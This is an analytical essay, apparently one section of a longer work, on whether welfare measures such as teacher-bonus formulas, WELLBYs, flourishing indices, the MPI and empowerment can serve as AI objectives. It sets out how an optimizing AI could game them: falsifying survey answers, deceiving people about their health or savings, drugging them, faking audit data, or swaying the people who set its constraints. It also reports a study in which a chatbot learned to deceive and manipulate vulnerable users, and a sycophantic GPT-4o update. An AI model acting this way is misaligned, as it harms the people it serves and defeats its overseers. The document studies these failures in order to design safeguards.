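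About one teacher in five was still absent on a typical day, and as many pupils dropped out as before. Three-quarters of the teachers told interviewers they were setting more homework, but their pupils reported no increase. The gain on the formula had disappeared the year after the prizes ended.

This is a milder failure than the one in the two-task example. Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that other kinds of learning suffered, so the extra exam preparation probably displaced little, but it also had little value. They caution that their estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate gains in wider learning, and that a permanent scheme might have led teachers to put more effort into it.

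### Bonuses for teachers in India

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports a much better result from 300 rural schools in Andhra Pradesh, India. In 100 schools, each teacher's bonus depended on the progress of their own pupils in maths and language. In another 100, teachers' bonuses depended on the progress of the whole school. The remaining 100 had no bonuses. The bonuses averaged about 3% of a year's salary.

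The table shows the gains over comparison schools after two years, in standard deviations, beside those from Kenya.

| Trial | Rewarded tests | Unrewarded tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| India | 0.27 (maths), 0.17 (language) | 0.11 (science), 0.18 (social studies) |

The researchers checked whether the Indian gains came only from better test-taking technique. Pupils in the bonus schools did better on both new questions and questions repeated from earlier tests, on both multiple-choice and written questions, and on both textbook exercises and unfamiliar problems that required the same idea. Better maths and especially better language accounted for most of the improvement in the other two subjects. The bonuses also raised scores more than twice as much as giving schools an extra teacher or a cash grant, and cost about a quarter less.

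Muralidharan and Sundararaman had expected that this might happen. In their version of the two-task model, a teacher divides time between good teaching and coaching for the test. A bonus can still help if teachers were doing little of either before, or if coaching is nearly as useful as good teaching. Both conditions were plausible in India. On any given day a quarter of primary teachers were absent and fewer than half were teaching, so teachers could respond to the bonus by using idle time first, as the optimizer in Neth's example first spent its unused budget. Exams are also so central to Indian schooling that good teaching there may look a lot like exam preparation.

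Glewwe and colleagues suspected that some of the Indian gains were exam skills that carried over from one subject to another, and thought later results would show whether this was so. The trial continued, and pupils who had spent all five years of primary school under individual bonuses finished 0.52 standard deviations ahead in science and 0.30 ahead in social studies, which is hard to attribute to exam technique. Bonuses shared by a whole school had a smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant by the end of primary school.

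One good trial does not show that such bonuses generally work. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite trials in New York and Tennessee in which performance pay had no effect on learning. Glewwe and colleagues describe a scheme in Kentucky that raised scores on the rewarded test by more than half a standard deviation but had much smaller effects on another test. They also cite research showing that school districts in Virginia put more calories into school lunches on important test days.

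### Why the results differ

These cases differ most clearly in who recorded the figures. Chinese local governments, the health ministries in GAVI's scheme and African schools all supplied the numbers that brought them rewards, and all three sets of numbers were too high. In both teacher trials, outsiders supervised the exams, and the researchers found cheating at only one school in Kenya and in two cases in India. Nobody assigned the method of data collection at random, so other differences may have contributed. But enrolment figures diverged from the surveys only after the same schools began to receive money per pupil, which is difficult to explain in any other way.

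Outside collection did not help with the main problem in Kenya, where the exam results were mostly genuine but the formula gave many points just for a pupil's attendance at the exam. In India, a pupil who missed the final test counted as having made no progress, so getting that pupil to attend earned the teacher credit only for what the pupil had learned. The Kenyan rule was a sensible way to protect weak pupils, but it became the largest source of the gain.

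The size of the reward explains little of the difference between the Indian and Kenyan results. The average Indian bonus was 3% of a year's salary, or about a third of a month's pay, which is within the range of the Kenyan prizes. The schemes differed more in how they paid, since individual Indian teachers earned something for every point of progress beyond a low threshold, while Kenyan teachers won or lost together with their whole school. Stronger incentives seem to increase false reporting. Martinez finds that governments exaggerate more when they have more to gain from it, which suggests that large rewards are riskiest when the recipient also keeps the records.

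### From officials to an AI

The people in these studies were slow to find a measure's weak points. Some Kenyan teachers did not fully realise until the first award ceremony that absent pupils lowered their chances of winning. An AI could read the formula and compare thousands of responses to it before its first decision, so it would probably find the points for attendance immediately. It would also consider options that no teacher has the power to carry out.

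An AI might lack some of the restraints that officials have. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a teacher on a fixed salary willingly does some work that earns nothing extra. A system that cares only about its score would do no work that doesn't raise it. But the officials who exaggerated wanted money, promotion or political survival, and an AI might not want any of these. The studies of false reporting are therefore most relevant to an AI whose objective is the reported figure. They also apply to an AI that wants to pass its audits, perhaps because people would replace it if it failed.

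An AI is easier to study than an official because evaluators can give two identical copies of it the same decision, reward only one for the indicator, and compare what they do. Glewwe and colleagues needed 100 schools in Kenya to estimate the average effect of prizes on teachers, and could never observe the same teacher in the same year with and without them. Evaluators can also record everything an AI does, whereas Glewwe and colleagues had to rely on headmasters' reports of exam-preparation sessions. Such tests are informative only if the AI behaves the same way in real use. And because evaluators can't repeat a country's history under different conditions, they would need a simulator, which may have serious errors, as in Mi and colleagues' tax experiment.

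Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer should give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the other tasks to somebody else. By this reasoning, a health ministry might reward an AI for delivering vaccines to clinics on time, which the clinics can confirm, and leave decisions about patients to staff on fixed salaries. Running a whole economy, by contrast, mixes tasks that are easy to measure with many that are not.

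Auditors of an AI would also need data that the AI does not control, and separate offices may not be enough to provide such data. Autocracies have less room to inflate their trade figures because each shipment also appears in another country's records. If copies of the same AI kept both countries' customs records, the figures could match and still be false.

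## Life satisfaction and flourishing surveys

Auditors can also get evidence from the people an AI affects, and statistical agencies already ask people how their lives are going. The standard British question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", answered on a scale from 0 to 10. The Cantril ladder, a related version, asks people to picture a ladder that runs from the worst possible life for them to the best, and to name the step they stand on. Unlike the HDI, these questions let each person decide how much health, money or company matters. But the answers also depend on mood, memory and expectations, which may be easier for an AI to change than a death rate.

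### From a survey answer to a sum of money

The British government assigns a monetary value to life satisfaction, measured in WELLBYs. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the official manual for judging public spending, defines a WELLBY as one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. Analysts estimate the effect of a flood or a lost job from statistical relationships between such events and life satisfaction, holding other factors constant, rather than by asking people how much the event affected them.

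HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, published in 2021, values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure is as consistent as possible with the value the government already puts on a year of healthy life, and the upper one comes from research on what people would pay for more satisfaction. In one of the Treasury's examples, a trial finds that a policy raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years. If 1,000 people took part, the sum would be

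0.2 points × 2 years × 1,000 people = 400 WELLBYs

400 × £13,000 = £5.2 million

Without discounting the second year, the range is £4 million to £6.4 million. A scheme costing £4.5 million would therefore pass at the central value but fail at the lowest.

The choice of method also affects the valuation. A study for the water company Anglian Water used life satisfaction data to value the harm from sewage flooding inside a home at £145,220 per property, according to HM Treasury. When researchers asked customers about reducing the risk of such a flood, the figure was £101,500.

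A WELLBY has the same value whoever receives it. An AI that maximised WELLBYs would therefore raise a contented person's life satisfaction from 8 to 9 rather than a miserable person's from 2 to 3 if doing so cost slightly less. Officials could give more weight to improvements at the lower end of the scale, and they could ask the public to help choose the weights. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) reports a survey experiment that set the importance of moving someone from 2 to 3 at 100 and asked people to rate other improvements against it.

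### The Global Flourishing Study

Someone can be satisfied with life and still be lonely or ill. Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, defines flourishing as "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good". His questionnaire covers five domains that nearly everyone wants for their own sake: happiness (including satisfaction with life), health of body and mind, a sense of purpose, good character, and close relationships. It also includes a sixth, financial and material stability, because it helps sustain the others.

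The Global Flourishing Study uses this framework to follow about 200,000 people in 22 countries over several years, at a cost of $43.4 million. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh et al., 2025) reports that life satisfaction and happiness were on average highest among people who were older, married, retired or better educated, and among those who attended religious services more than once a week. People who had attended services regularly as children tended to report higher well-being as adults.

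These results show who scores highly, but not whether changing people's lives would raise their scores. Happier people may be more likely to marry, for example, so an AI that pushed people into marriage might not raise anyone's score. Differences between countries are also hard to interpret. In the study's first results, Indonesia had the highest average for flourishing and Japan the lowest, which could mean that Indonesians are flourishing more or that Japanese respondents are more reluctant to give high scores.

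### Whether the answers can be averaged

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that survey answers almost never justify a claim that one group is happier on average than another. The answers rank feelings but do not measure the distances between them. Suppose everyone in town A answers "pretty happy", while in town B 60% answer "not too happy" and 40% answer "very happy". If the three answers stand for 1, 2 and 3 units of happiness, A averages 2 and B averages 1.8. If "very happy" stands for 4 units instead, the same answers give B an average of 2.2, which is higher than A's.

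Bond and Lang checked nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that the data did not meet their conditions for a reliable ranking. In an earlier draft, they showed that even the direction of change in men's happiness relative to women's depends on whether happiness follows a bell curve or a more lopsided distribution.

*A Happy Probability* (2024), a reply from Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, argues that this sets the wrong standard. The steps on the scale may be close enough to equal that the difference doesn't matter in practice.

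One way to test satisfaction scores is to check whether they predict what people do next. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used roughly 700,000 survey observations from Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia to relate people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health to whether they had moved, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital a year later. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted these events better than a set of facts about income, work, family and education, though often by a small margin. The chance of leaving a home, partner or job also fell fairly steadily with each extra point of satisfaction.

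This is good evidence that the numbers measure something real, but weaker evidence that the steps between them are equal. A steady fall in departures shows equal steps only if departures change evenly with feelings. The main analysis also compares people with themselves in other years, so it can't show that one person's 7 means the same as another's.

Slightly unequal steps on a life satisfaction scale matter more to an optimizer than to most researchers. Suppose going from 8 to 9 is a 30% bigger gain in happiness than going from 2 to 3. A researcher who reports that both changes help people is still right. But an AI maximizing WELLBYs would move 120 people from 2 to 3 rather than 100 people from 8 to 9, even though the second option would produce about 8% more happiness.

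### Whether people change how they use the scale

In many countries, average reported life satisfaction has hardly changed through decades of economic growth, although richer people report more of it than poorer people. This is the Easterlin paradox, named after the economist Richard Easterlin, who explained it by a *hedonic treadmill*, in which expectations rise with incomes and leave people no more satisfied than before. The rival explanation, *rescaling*, is that people do become more satisfied but also rate their lives more strictly, because the best life they can imagine has improved.

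*Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) estimates rescaling from people's memories. Suppose someone rates their life 6 in 2015 and 6 in 2020, but in 2020 also rates their life in 2015 at 5. By their 2020 standard, their life has improved by a point, but the original answers show no change. The paper applies a version of this method, with a correction for memory errors, to American surveys from 1959 to 2008. The corrected series rises roughly in line with GDP per person, though how closely depends on the assumption about how people rescale.

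In *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, Harrison (2025) measured how much major life events change people's reported happiness. In German surveys from 1991 to 2022, the average effect of five events, including unemployment and the death of a spouse, shrank by about 35%. If losing a job hurts as much as it used to, a smaller drop in the score means each point now covers a wider range of happiness. Harrison calculates that true happiness could be up to 50% higher than reported happiness.

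Neither method is conclusive. Losing a job may really hurt less than it once did, although Harrison adjusted for people's ages and for how common each event was. Harrison also points out that the memory method works only if memory distorts the past in the same way in every period. The forum post *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time* argues against rescaling because a stretched scale should also have weakened the link between low satisfaction and big life decisions. Prati and Senik accept that no study has definitively separated rescaling from the treadmill.

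Wars and epidemics show a weakness in using life satisfaction as a constraint. Average life satisfaction in Ukraine was the same in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, so a rule that an AI must not let reported satisfaction drop would not have detected the invasion. Average life satisfaction also stayed surprisingly flat around the world in 2020, when more than half of humanity was under lockdown. Prati and Senik's corrected index falls in both cases.

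### Five ways to raise the score without improving lives

Reported satisfaction is highest when everybody answers 10. An optimizer could work towards that by making people's lives better, but it would also have these options:

1. **Change the answers.** It could leave unhappy people out of the sample, survey everyone else on holiday, or enter the tens itself.
2. **Change how people use the scale.** Just before the question, it could show them how badly others live. They would feel no better about their own lives but might mark them more generously.
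3. **Lower their expectations.** It could keep people from learning that better lives are possible. Adaptation of this kind among deprived people is one of the main arguments for measuring capabilities instead.
4. **Change their beliefs.** It could hide a diagnosis, or tell people that their savings are safe when the money has gone.
5. **Change their feelings directly.** It could use drugs or brain stimulation and leave everything else in their lives as it was.

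Kaiser and Oswald's work suggests a check on false answers and generous marking. If scores rise but people leave their jobs and partners as often as before, something is wrong with the scores. This check would miss lowered expectations and false beliefs, because people who think they are doing well don't leave. Auditors could uncover the false beliefs by comparing what people think with their bank and medical records. Drugs are harder to classify, because someone who holds that only feelings matter would say that a safe drug that made people permanently content had improved their lives, and no survey could disprove that view.

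### Systems rewarded by human reactions

Life satisfaction surveys are slow, so technology companies have mostly optimised for quicker signals, such as comments and thumbs-up ratings. In January 2018 Facebook announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", partly because it believed that contact with friends and family was good for people's well-being. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021 that the company gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30. This formula could not distinguish angry arguments, which produce many long comments, from other conversations. Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it spread better. Facebook replied that its ranking was not the cause of the world's divisions.

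Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users as its reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to tell users that a failed flight booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In conversations modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

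Most real users would not reward such advice, so the researchers also ran a version in which only 2% of users were vulnerable to it. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character, and it treated everyone else properly. A check on average behaviour would probably have missed this, and the trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped somewhat, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation instead.

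The users were simulated, and the researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. But a milder version of the problem soon reached the public. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Automated tests had looked good, and users in a trial had seemed to like the model. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers, whose judgment served as a held-out indicator, had correctly felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

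*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Some used no chatbot, and the rest discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. People with the agreeable chatbot felt better after each session and found the conversations more helpful than people in the other chatbot groups did. But they ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the agreeable one.

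The difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory. As with the Easterlin paradox, the drop could mean either that people's friendships got worse or that their standards rose. People with the agreeable chatbot spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one did, so their friendships may have been just as good. Ibrahim and colleagues favour an explanation similar to rising standards. Feeling nearly as well understood by a chatbot as by friends seemed to account for much of the drop. Under either reading, a developer who looked only at ratings of the conversations would have concluded that the agreeable chatbot was best for people.

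### Scoring AI on flourishing

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, a group that includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that AI should actively support flourishing as well as avoid harm. Ruan and colleagues write that positive alignment should leave room for different ideas of a good life and let users direct it.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark is an early attempt to score language models on human flourishing. Hilliard and colleagues put 1,229 questions to 28 models and had other language models judge the open-ended answers. They scored the models on VanderWeele's six domains, plus faith and spirituality. A model's overall score is the geometric mean of its seven domain scores, the type of average the HDI also uses. The best model scored 72 out of 100, and models did worst on faith, character and meaning.

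Even a geometric mean can hide a very weak domain. A model with 20 for health and 95 for everything else would score 76, one point more than a model with 75 in every domain. Setting a minimum score for each domain would prevent this. The choice of domains also affects the result. VanderWeele regards religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a part of it, and *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) describes a later version of the benchmark that scores models from a Christian standpoint. Above all, the benchmark grades what models write and does not observe whether anyone's life improves, so training a model on it would teach the model to write answers that the judges score highly.

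### Return on Flourishing

In August 2026 Ruan and colleagues proposed measuring the effects themselves. Their index F covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. It is a weighted sum of the six, and the weights add up to 1. From it they derive *Return on Flourishing*, the change in flourishing divided by the resources that produced it:

RoF = ΔF / C

They also suggest an objective for AI systems that combines F with a conventional goal Π, such as profit or output:

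R = αΠ + βF

As AI makes goods abundant, β should approach 1, so that flourishing becomes the dominant goal.

A weighted sum lets a gain in one dimension offset a loss in another. Suppose all six dimensions have equal weights and score 6 out of 10, and an AI raises financial well-being to 10 while relational well-being falls to 3. F rises from 6 to about 6.17, so RoF is positive. To prevent this, Ruan and colleagues add safeguards they call *non-compensatory*. An organisation should normally expand an AI project only if no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold and no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss. The result must also hold under other reasonable weights, and the project must do at least as well as the alternatives. With a threshold of 5 for relational well-being, the project in the example would fail.

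But these safeguards are rules for the people who approve a project, and the formula for R does not contain them. An AI that maximised R would accept the loss of relationships. It would take the safeguards into account only if its designers also imposed them as constraints, and then it would have a reason to push each dimension down to its threshold whenever that raised R. Ruan and colleagues caution that RoF is not a ready-made reward function, and designers should take that caution literally.

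The formulas have other weaknesses as targets. If Π is profit in dollars and F runs from 0 to 10, setting β at 1 gives flourishing almost no influence unless α is tiny, so the designers would first have to put both on a common scale. RoF is a ratio, so it can favour small projects. A project that adds 1 unit of flourishing at a cost of 1 has twice the RoF of one that adds 50 units at a cost of 100. An optimizer could also raise RoF by shifting costs onto people whose losses nobody records.

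Ruan and colleagues also want faster data than surveys provide, and suggest adding records such as sickness absence and the use of support services. They warn that these records can be ambiguous, since more people may use a service because they are worse off or because it has become easier to reach. An AI in charge of a workplace could improve the absence figures by making it harder to call in sick.

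The proposal works better as an audit. Ruan and colleagues imagine a company that introduces generative AI into about 2,000 jobs over twelve months, starting with some units and using the others for comparison. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers report less autonomy, security and meaning in their work. This would count as a success in an ordinary business appraisal, but the safeguards would require the company to redesign the jobs and measure again.

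Comparing similar units over a single year avoids much of the trouble with life satisfaction scales, because any general change in how people rate their lives should affect both groups. The comparison does not correct for changes the AI itself causes in how its users rate their lives, as the agreeable chatbots may have done. The company would therefore need to check the answers against other data, such as resignations, and keep the AI from writing the questionnaire or discussing it with staff.

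## Capabilities: measuring what people are able to do

People who have never had much choice may learn to expect little and say in surveys that they are satisfied. Amartya Sen proposed looking instead at the choices people have. Real choices would be harder for an AI to fake than reported satisfaction, but they are also harder to measure.

### Resources, functionings and capabilities

Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, distinguishes *resources*, such as food and income, from *functionings* and *capabilities*. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as taking part in public life or being well nourished. A capability is the freedom to achieve such functionings. Sen compares Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule in India, with a famine victim. Both went without food, so their functioning was the same, but only Gandhi could have eaten.

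An AI that maximised nourishment would have force-fed Gandhi during his fasts. *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (Nussbaum, 2003) gives a milder example. The Amish, a Christian group in the United States, support everyone's right to vote but believe it is wrong for the Amish themselves to take part in politics. An AI that maximised turnout would make them vote, while one that protected the capability to vote would only make sure they could.

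The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) points out that most people would put nourishment ahead of choice for infants and people with advanced dementia. Including this exception in an AI's instructions would be risky, because the AI could get around any refusal by classifying the person as unable to choose.

Measures of capabilities also have to account for whether people can exercise them together. A poor single parent may be able to hold a job or look after the children at home, but not both. A survey that measured each separately would count both as available, even though the parent has to give up one to have the other.

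### Why equal resources give unequal freedom

A bicycle helps people get around only if they can ride it, if local custom allows them to, and if there are usable roads. Sen's followers call such personal, social and environmental conditions *conversion factors*, because they determine how much functioning a person gets out of a resource. A disabled person may need to spend much of an ordinary income on a wheelchair, leaving less for everything else. An AI that gave everyone the same income would leave that person with fewer opportunities than others.

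Other people's wealth also affects what a person can do with a given income. Sen cites Adam Smith's remark that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame depend on what others wear. If the owners of an automated economy grew much richer, everyone else might need a better phone or a car to apply for jobs and see friends, so their capabilities could shrink even if their incomes stayed the same.

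### When people adapt to deprivation

In a 2002 editorial, Sen compared how much illness people reported in the United States and in two Indian states, Kerala and Bihar. Americans reported the most and people in Bihar the least, so by this measure Bihar was the healthiest of the three, despite its poor health care. Kerala still reported the most illness of any Indian state in 2018, at 294 cases per 1,000 people compared with 79 nationally, according to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that richer Indians also tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although their death rates are lower.

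Sen's explanation is that people with little schooling and few doctors may consider treatable illness normal. An AI rewarded for reducing reported illness could therefore earn reward by closing clinics. Some of the difference in reported illness may be real, since people who live longer have more years in which to be ill. But it would be hard to argue that Bihar, where people reported less illness, was healthier than the United States.

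The argument that contentment may result from deprivation can also be abused. Someone has to decide when to disbelieve people who say they are content, and an AI with that power could dismiss anyone who liked their life as it was. Sen accepts that people know best about some things, such as their own pain. Supplementing reports of satisfaction with other evidence is safer than overruling them.

### Who writes the list

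Nussbaum thinks that anyone who wants to use capabilities to judge a society must say which ones matter. Promoting freedom in general may not even be a coherent goal, because freedoms conflict: a firm's freedom to pollute limits other people's freedom to enjoy clean air. Some freedoms, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race, are bad in themselves. Nussbaum therefore lists ten central capabilities:

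- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, including safety from assault
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, which means forming and questioning one's own plan of life
- affiliation with others, including being treated as an equal
- living with concern for other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

A society that leaves anyone below a minimum threshold on any of these capabilities is not fully just, and more of one cannot make up for too little of another. The list is deliberately general so that each country can fill in the details, and Nussbaum expects to revise it. Nussbaum (2014) compares its demands to those of a well-written national constitution.

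Sen objects to theorists fixing a single permanent list of capabilities, but he accepts lists made for a particular purpose and helped design the HDI, which uses a very short one. Leaving a capability off a fixed list gives it a weight of zero in all circumstances. At India's independence in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on basic health and elementary schooling and worry less about whether people could communicate across the country. Since the spread of the internet, that ability has mattered to all Indians. Sen also rejects a fixed order of priority, under which the smallest gain in nutrition might outweigh any loss of shelter. He would leave both the list and the weights to public discussion.

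An engineer who based an AI's specification on Nussbaum's list would give the AI ten constraints. The engineer would not need exchange rates between them, which caused so much trouble in the HDI, but would have to define "play" in a way an inspector could check. Many countries cannot yet bring everyone up to every threshold, and the engineer would have to choose which thresholds the AI should prioritize there. Nussbaum allows such priorities as a temporary measure.

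Following Sen, the engineer would specify who takes part in the discussion, how often they revise the list, and how their decisions reach the AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sen has never explained in detail how this procedure should work, and the philosopher Morten Byskov has counted at least 14 methods for selecting capabilities. Because the list could be revised, the AI would not be stuck with the priorities of 1947. But an AI hindered by the list would have a reason to influence the discussion, so it would have to be kept out of that discussion.

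Sen's and Nussbaum's approaches are closer in practice than their dispute suggests. Sen expects some basic capabilities to appear on every society's list, and Nussbaum's list is open to amendment. Both approaches are compatible with a short list of minimums that only people, not the AI, can change.

Even a good list of capabilities would not guarantee fair treatment. Women tend to live longer than men who get the same medical care, so an AI told only to equalise people's capability to live long could give women less care for the same illnesses. Sen uses this example to show that capabilities describe people's opportunities but not the fairness of the process that produces them. A specification would need separate rules against discrimination.

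### How the Multidimensional Poverty Index works

The best-known measure in this tradition is the Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which UNDP publishes with researchers at Oxford. It uses a method devised by the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) weights health, education and living standards at one-third each.

| Dimension | Indicators | Weight of each indicator |
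|---|---|---|
| Health | Nutrition, child mortality | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling, school attendance | 1/6 |
| Standard of living | Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing, assets | 1/18 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Compare each household with a minimum standard for each indicator. A household that cooks with wood, for example, counts as deprived in cooking fuel.
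2. Add up the weights of the household's deprivations to get a score between 0 and 1, and give that score to everyone who lives there.
3. Count people as poor if their score is a third or more.
4. Multiply the share of people who are poor (H) by the average score of the poor, called the intensity (A), so that MPI = H × A.

A family with a child out of school has a score of 1/6. If it also cooks with wood and lacks electricity and a decent toilet, its score rises to 1/3, and everyone in it counts as poor.

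Suppose 4 people in a group of 10 are poor, two with scores of 1/3 and two with scores of 2/3. H is 0.4, A is 0.5 and the MPI is 0.2. If someone with a score of 2/3 gets electricity, that person is still poor, so H stays the same because it only reflects how many people are poor. But A falls, and the MPI drops to 0.194.

In the 2026 update of the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries, or 18.9%, were poor. In sub-Saharan Africa the share was 51.4%. On a like-for-like basis, the worldwide number rose by 51.5 million, the first increase since the index began in 2010. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) attributes 15.8 million of the increase to updated population estimates in 95 countries that had no new survey. In Angola and Zambia, the share of people in poverty fell, but the population grew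 fast enough that the number rose. A target of reducing the number of poor people would therefore reward an AI for preventing births, as the HDI does.

### What the index misses

The MPI records functionings because the options people don't use rarely show up in data. Two people who did not vote look the same in the records, even if one was not interested and the other lived 200 kilometres from the polling station. Sen suggested counting "refined" functionings, which include the alternatives a person had, so that fasting would be counted differently from starving, but this still requires finding out what the alternatives were. Computer scientists can calculate an agent's options from a model of its surroundings, but household surveys contain no such model. An AI could therefore reduce a country's MPI to zero, meaning no measured poverty, while confining every family to a comfortable flat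 with good food and a school in the building.

Because of the poverty line, the MPI can also fall further when help goes to someone less poor. In the group of ten, giving electricity to someone with a score of 2/3 lowered the MPI by 0.006. If someone with a score of exactly 1/3 gets it instead, that person no longer counts as poor, and the whole 1/3 drops out of the calculation. The MPI falls by 0.033, six times as much. An AI minimising the index would start with the people nearest the line and might leave the poorest until last.

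The MPI also leaves out hardship just above the poverty line. A family that has lost a child and has neither electricity nor safe water scores 5/18, which is below the one-third cutoff for poverty, so it adds nothing to the index. Among families counted as poor, a child's death adds only as much as lacking electricity, safe water and a toilet combined, and a second death in the same family adds nothing more.

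The household rules also make the MPI easier to manipulate. A household counts as not deprived in schooling if at least one member has six years of it, so an AI could lower the MPI by moving educated lodgers into uneducated families, without teaching anyone.

### Objective, audit or floor

These loopholes make the MPI a poor objective. Even without them, the index would be zero once everyone's deprivation score was below a third. It would then offer no guidance, although people might still be lonely, badly educated or unfree.

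The MPI is more useful for audits because a surveyor can see whether a family cooks with wood, and the answer does not depend on the family's mood or expectations. It also shows things that income figures miss. *Beyond a single metric* (Alkire, Nogales and Ouagague, 2026) compared the share of people who are poor by the MPI with the share living on less than $3 a day. The two rates were within ten percentage points of each other in only 12 of 40 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. In the other countries, either rate could be much higher than the other.

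Auditors should also decide in advance how to report progress, because an AI that wrote its own progress report could otherwise choose the most flattering measure. China cut its poverty rate from 9.5% to 4.2% between 2010 and 2014, a fall of more than half but only 5.3 percentage points. Alkire and colleagues recommend reporting the percentage-point change, the relative change and the number of poor people together. Delays in survey data are harder to fix. Only 13 of the 108 countries had new surveys in the 2026 update, so an AI could do damage for years before the index showed it.

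A measure of deprivation is probably best used as a constraint. Designers can justify a minimum for nutrition by pointing to what happens to people below it, without needing a theory of the ideal life.

But the floor should apply to each household, not to the national index. In the group of ten, an AI could push one person from comfort into poverty, with a deprivation score of 1/2, and give electricity to the two people with scores of 1/3. The number of poor people would fall from four to three and the MPI from 0.2 to 0.183. A limit on the index would allow this. A rule that the AI must not cause any household a new deprivation would forbid it, but might also block reforms that help millions and hurt a few. Designers could soften the rule by allowing such losses if the AI promptly makes up for them.

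The main objection to floors is that they permit stagnation. An AI could keep everyone at six years of schooling and an electric light forever and still satisfy the floor. Nussbaum's thresholds have the same gap, since her theory leaves open what a society owes people who have reached them. One reply is that floors are meant only as minimums, and people can pursue better lives above them for themselves. This reply works only if people keep the means to do so. An AI whose objective is GDP could deny them those means by meeting the floor with few resources and putting everything else into machines.

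A floor that rises with a society's wealth would partly answer the objection, and Smith's point about clothing is another reason to raise the floor. People rather than the AI would have to decide how fast it rises, because the AI could otherwise keep the floor low whenever a higher one got in the way of its objective.

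## Empowerment: a measure of human options that an AI can compute

Household surveys miss the options that people don't use, but an AI with a detailed model of its surroundings could find them by simulating where each action open to a person would lead. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed summarizing the result as a single number, *empowerment*. An AI can calculate it without a list of valuable freedoms or a guess about what the person wants. This makes it attractive as an objective, but it also means that an AI could raise it by giving people control over things they don't care about.

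### Counting options in bits

Empowerment is the greatest possible *mutual information* between a person's actions and the states that follow. Mutual information measures how much finding out one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty that the answer to a fair yes-or-no question removes. If A is the action and S is the later state,

empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S|A)]

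H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state if we don't know what the person did, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know. "Max" means the calculation uses whichever mixture of actions gives the highest value, even if no real person would behave that way.

Suppose someone can stay in a room or leave through a door, and each door leads to a different place. With one door, the person chooses between two results, so empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With four doors, there are five results, and empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. If the doors are locked, it is 0. Chance also lowers empowerment. If all four doors opened onto a walkway that carried people to one of the four places at random, the person would control only whether to leave, and empowerment would drop to 1 bit.

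Klyubin and colleagues measured an agent's control over its own surroundings. Others later applied the measure to a person whom an AI is helping, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) recount in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. Du and colleagues in 2020 and Myers and colleagues in 2024 were among the first to build such assistants. Du's group rewarded the assistant for the variety of final states the person could reach, and Myers's group for how much the person's actions influenced later states. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies the idea to writing. A language model estimates how predictable a person's next words are, and the assistant learns to complete the predictable stretches and leave the rest to the person.

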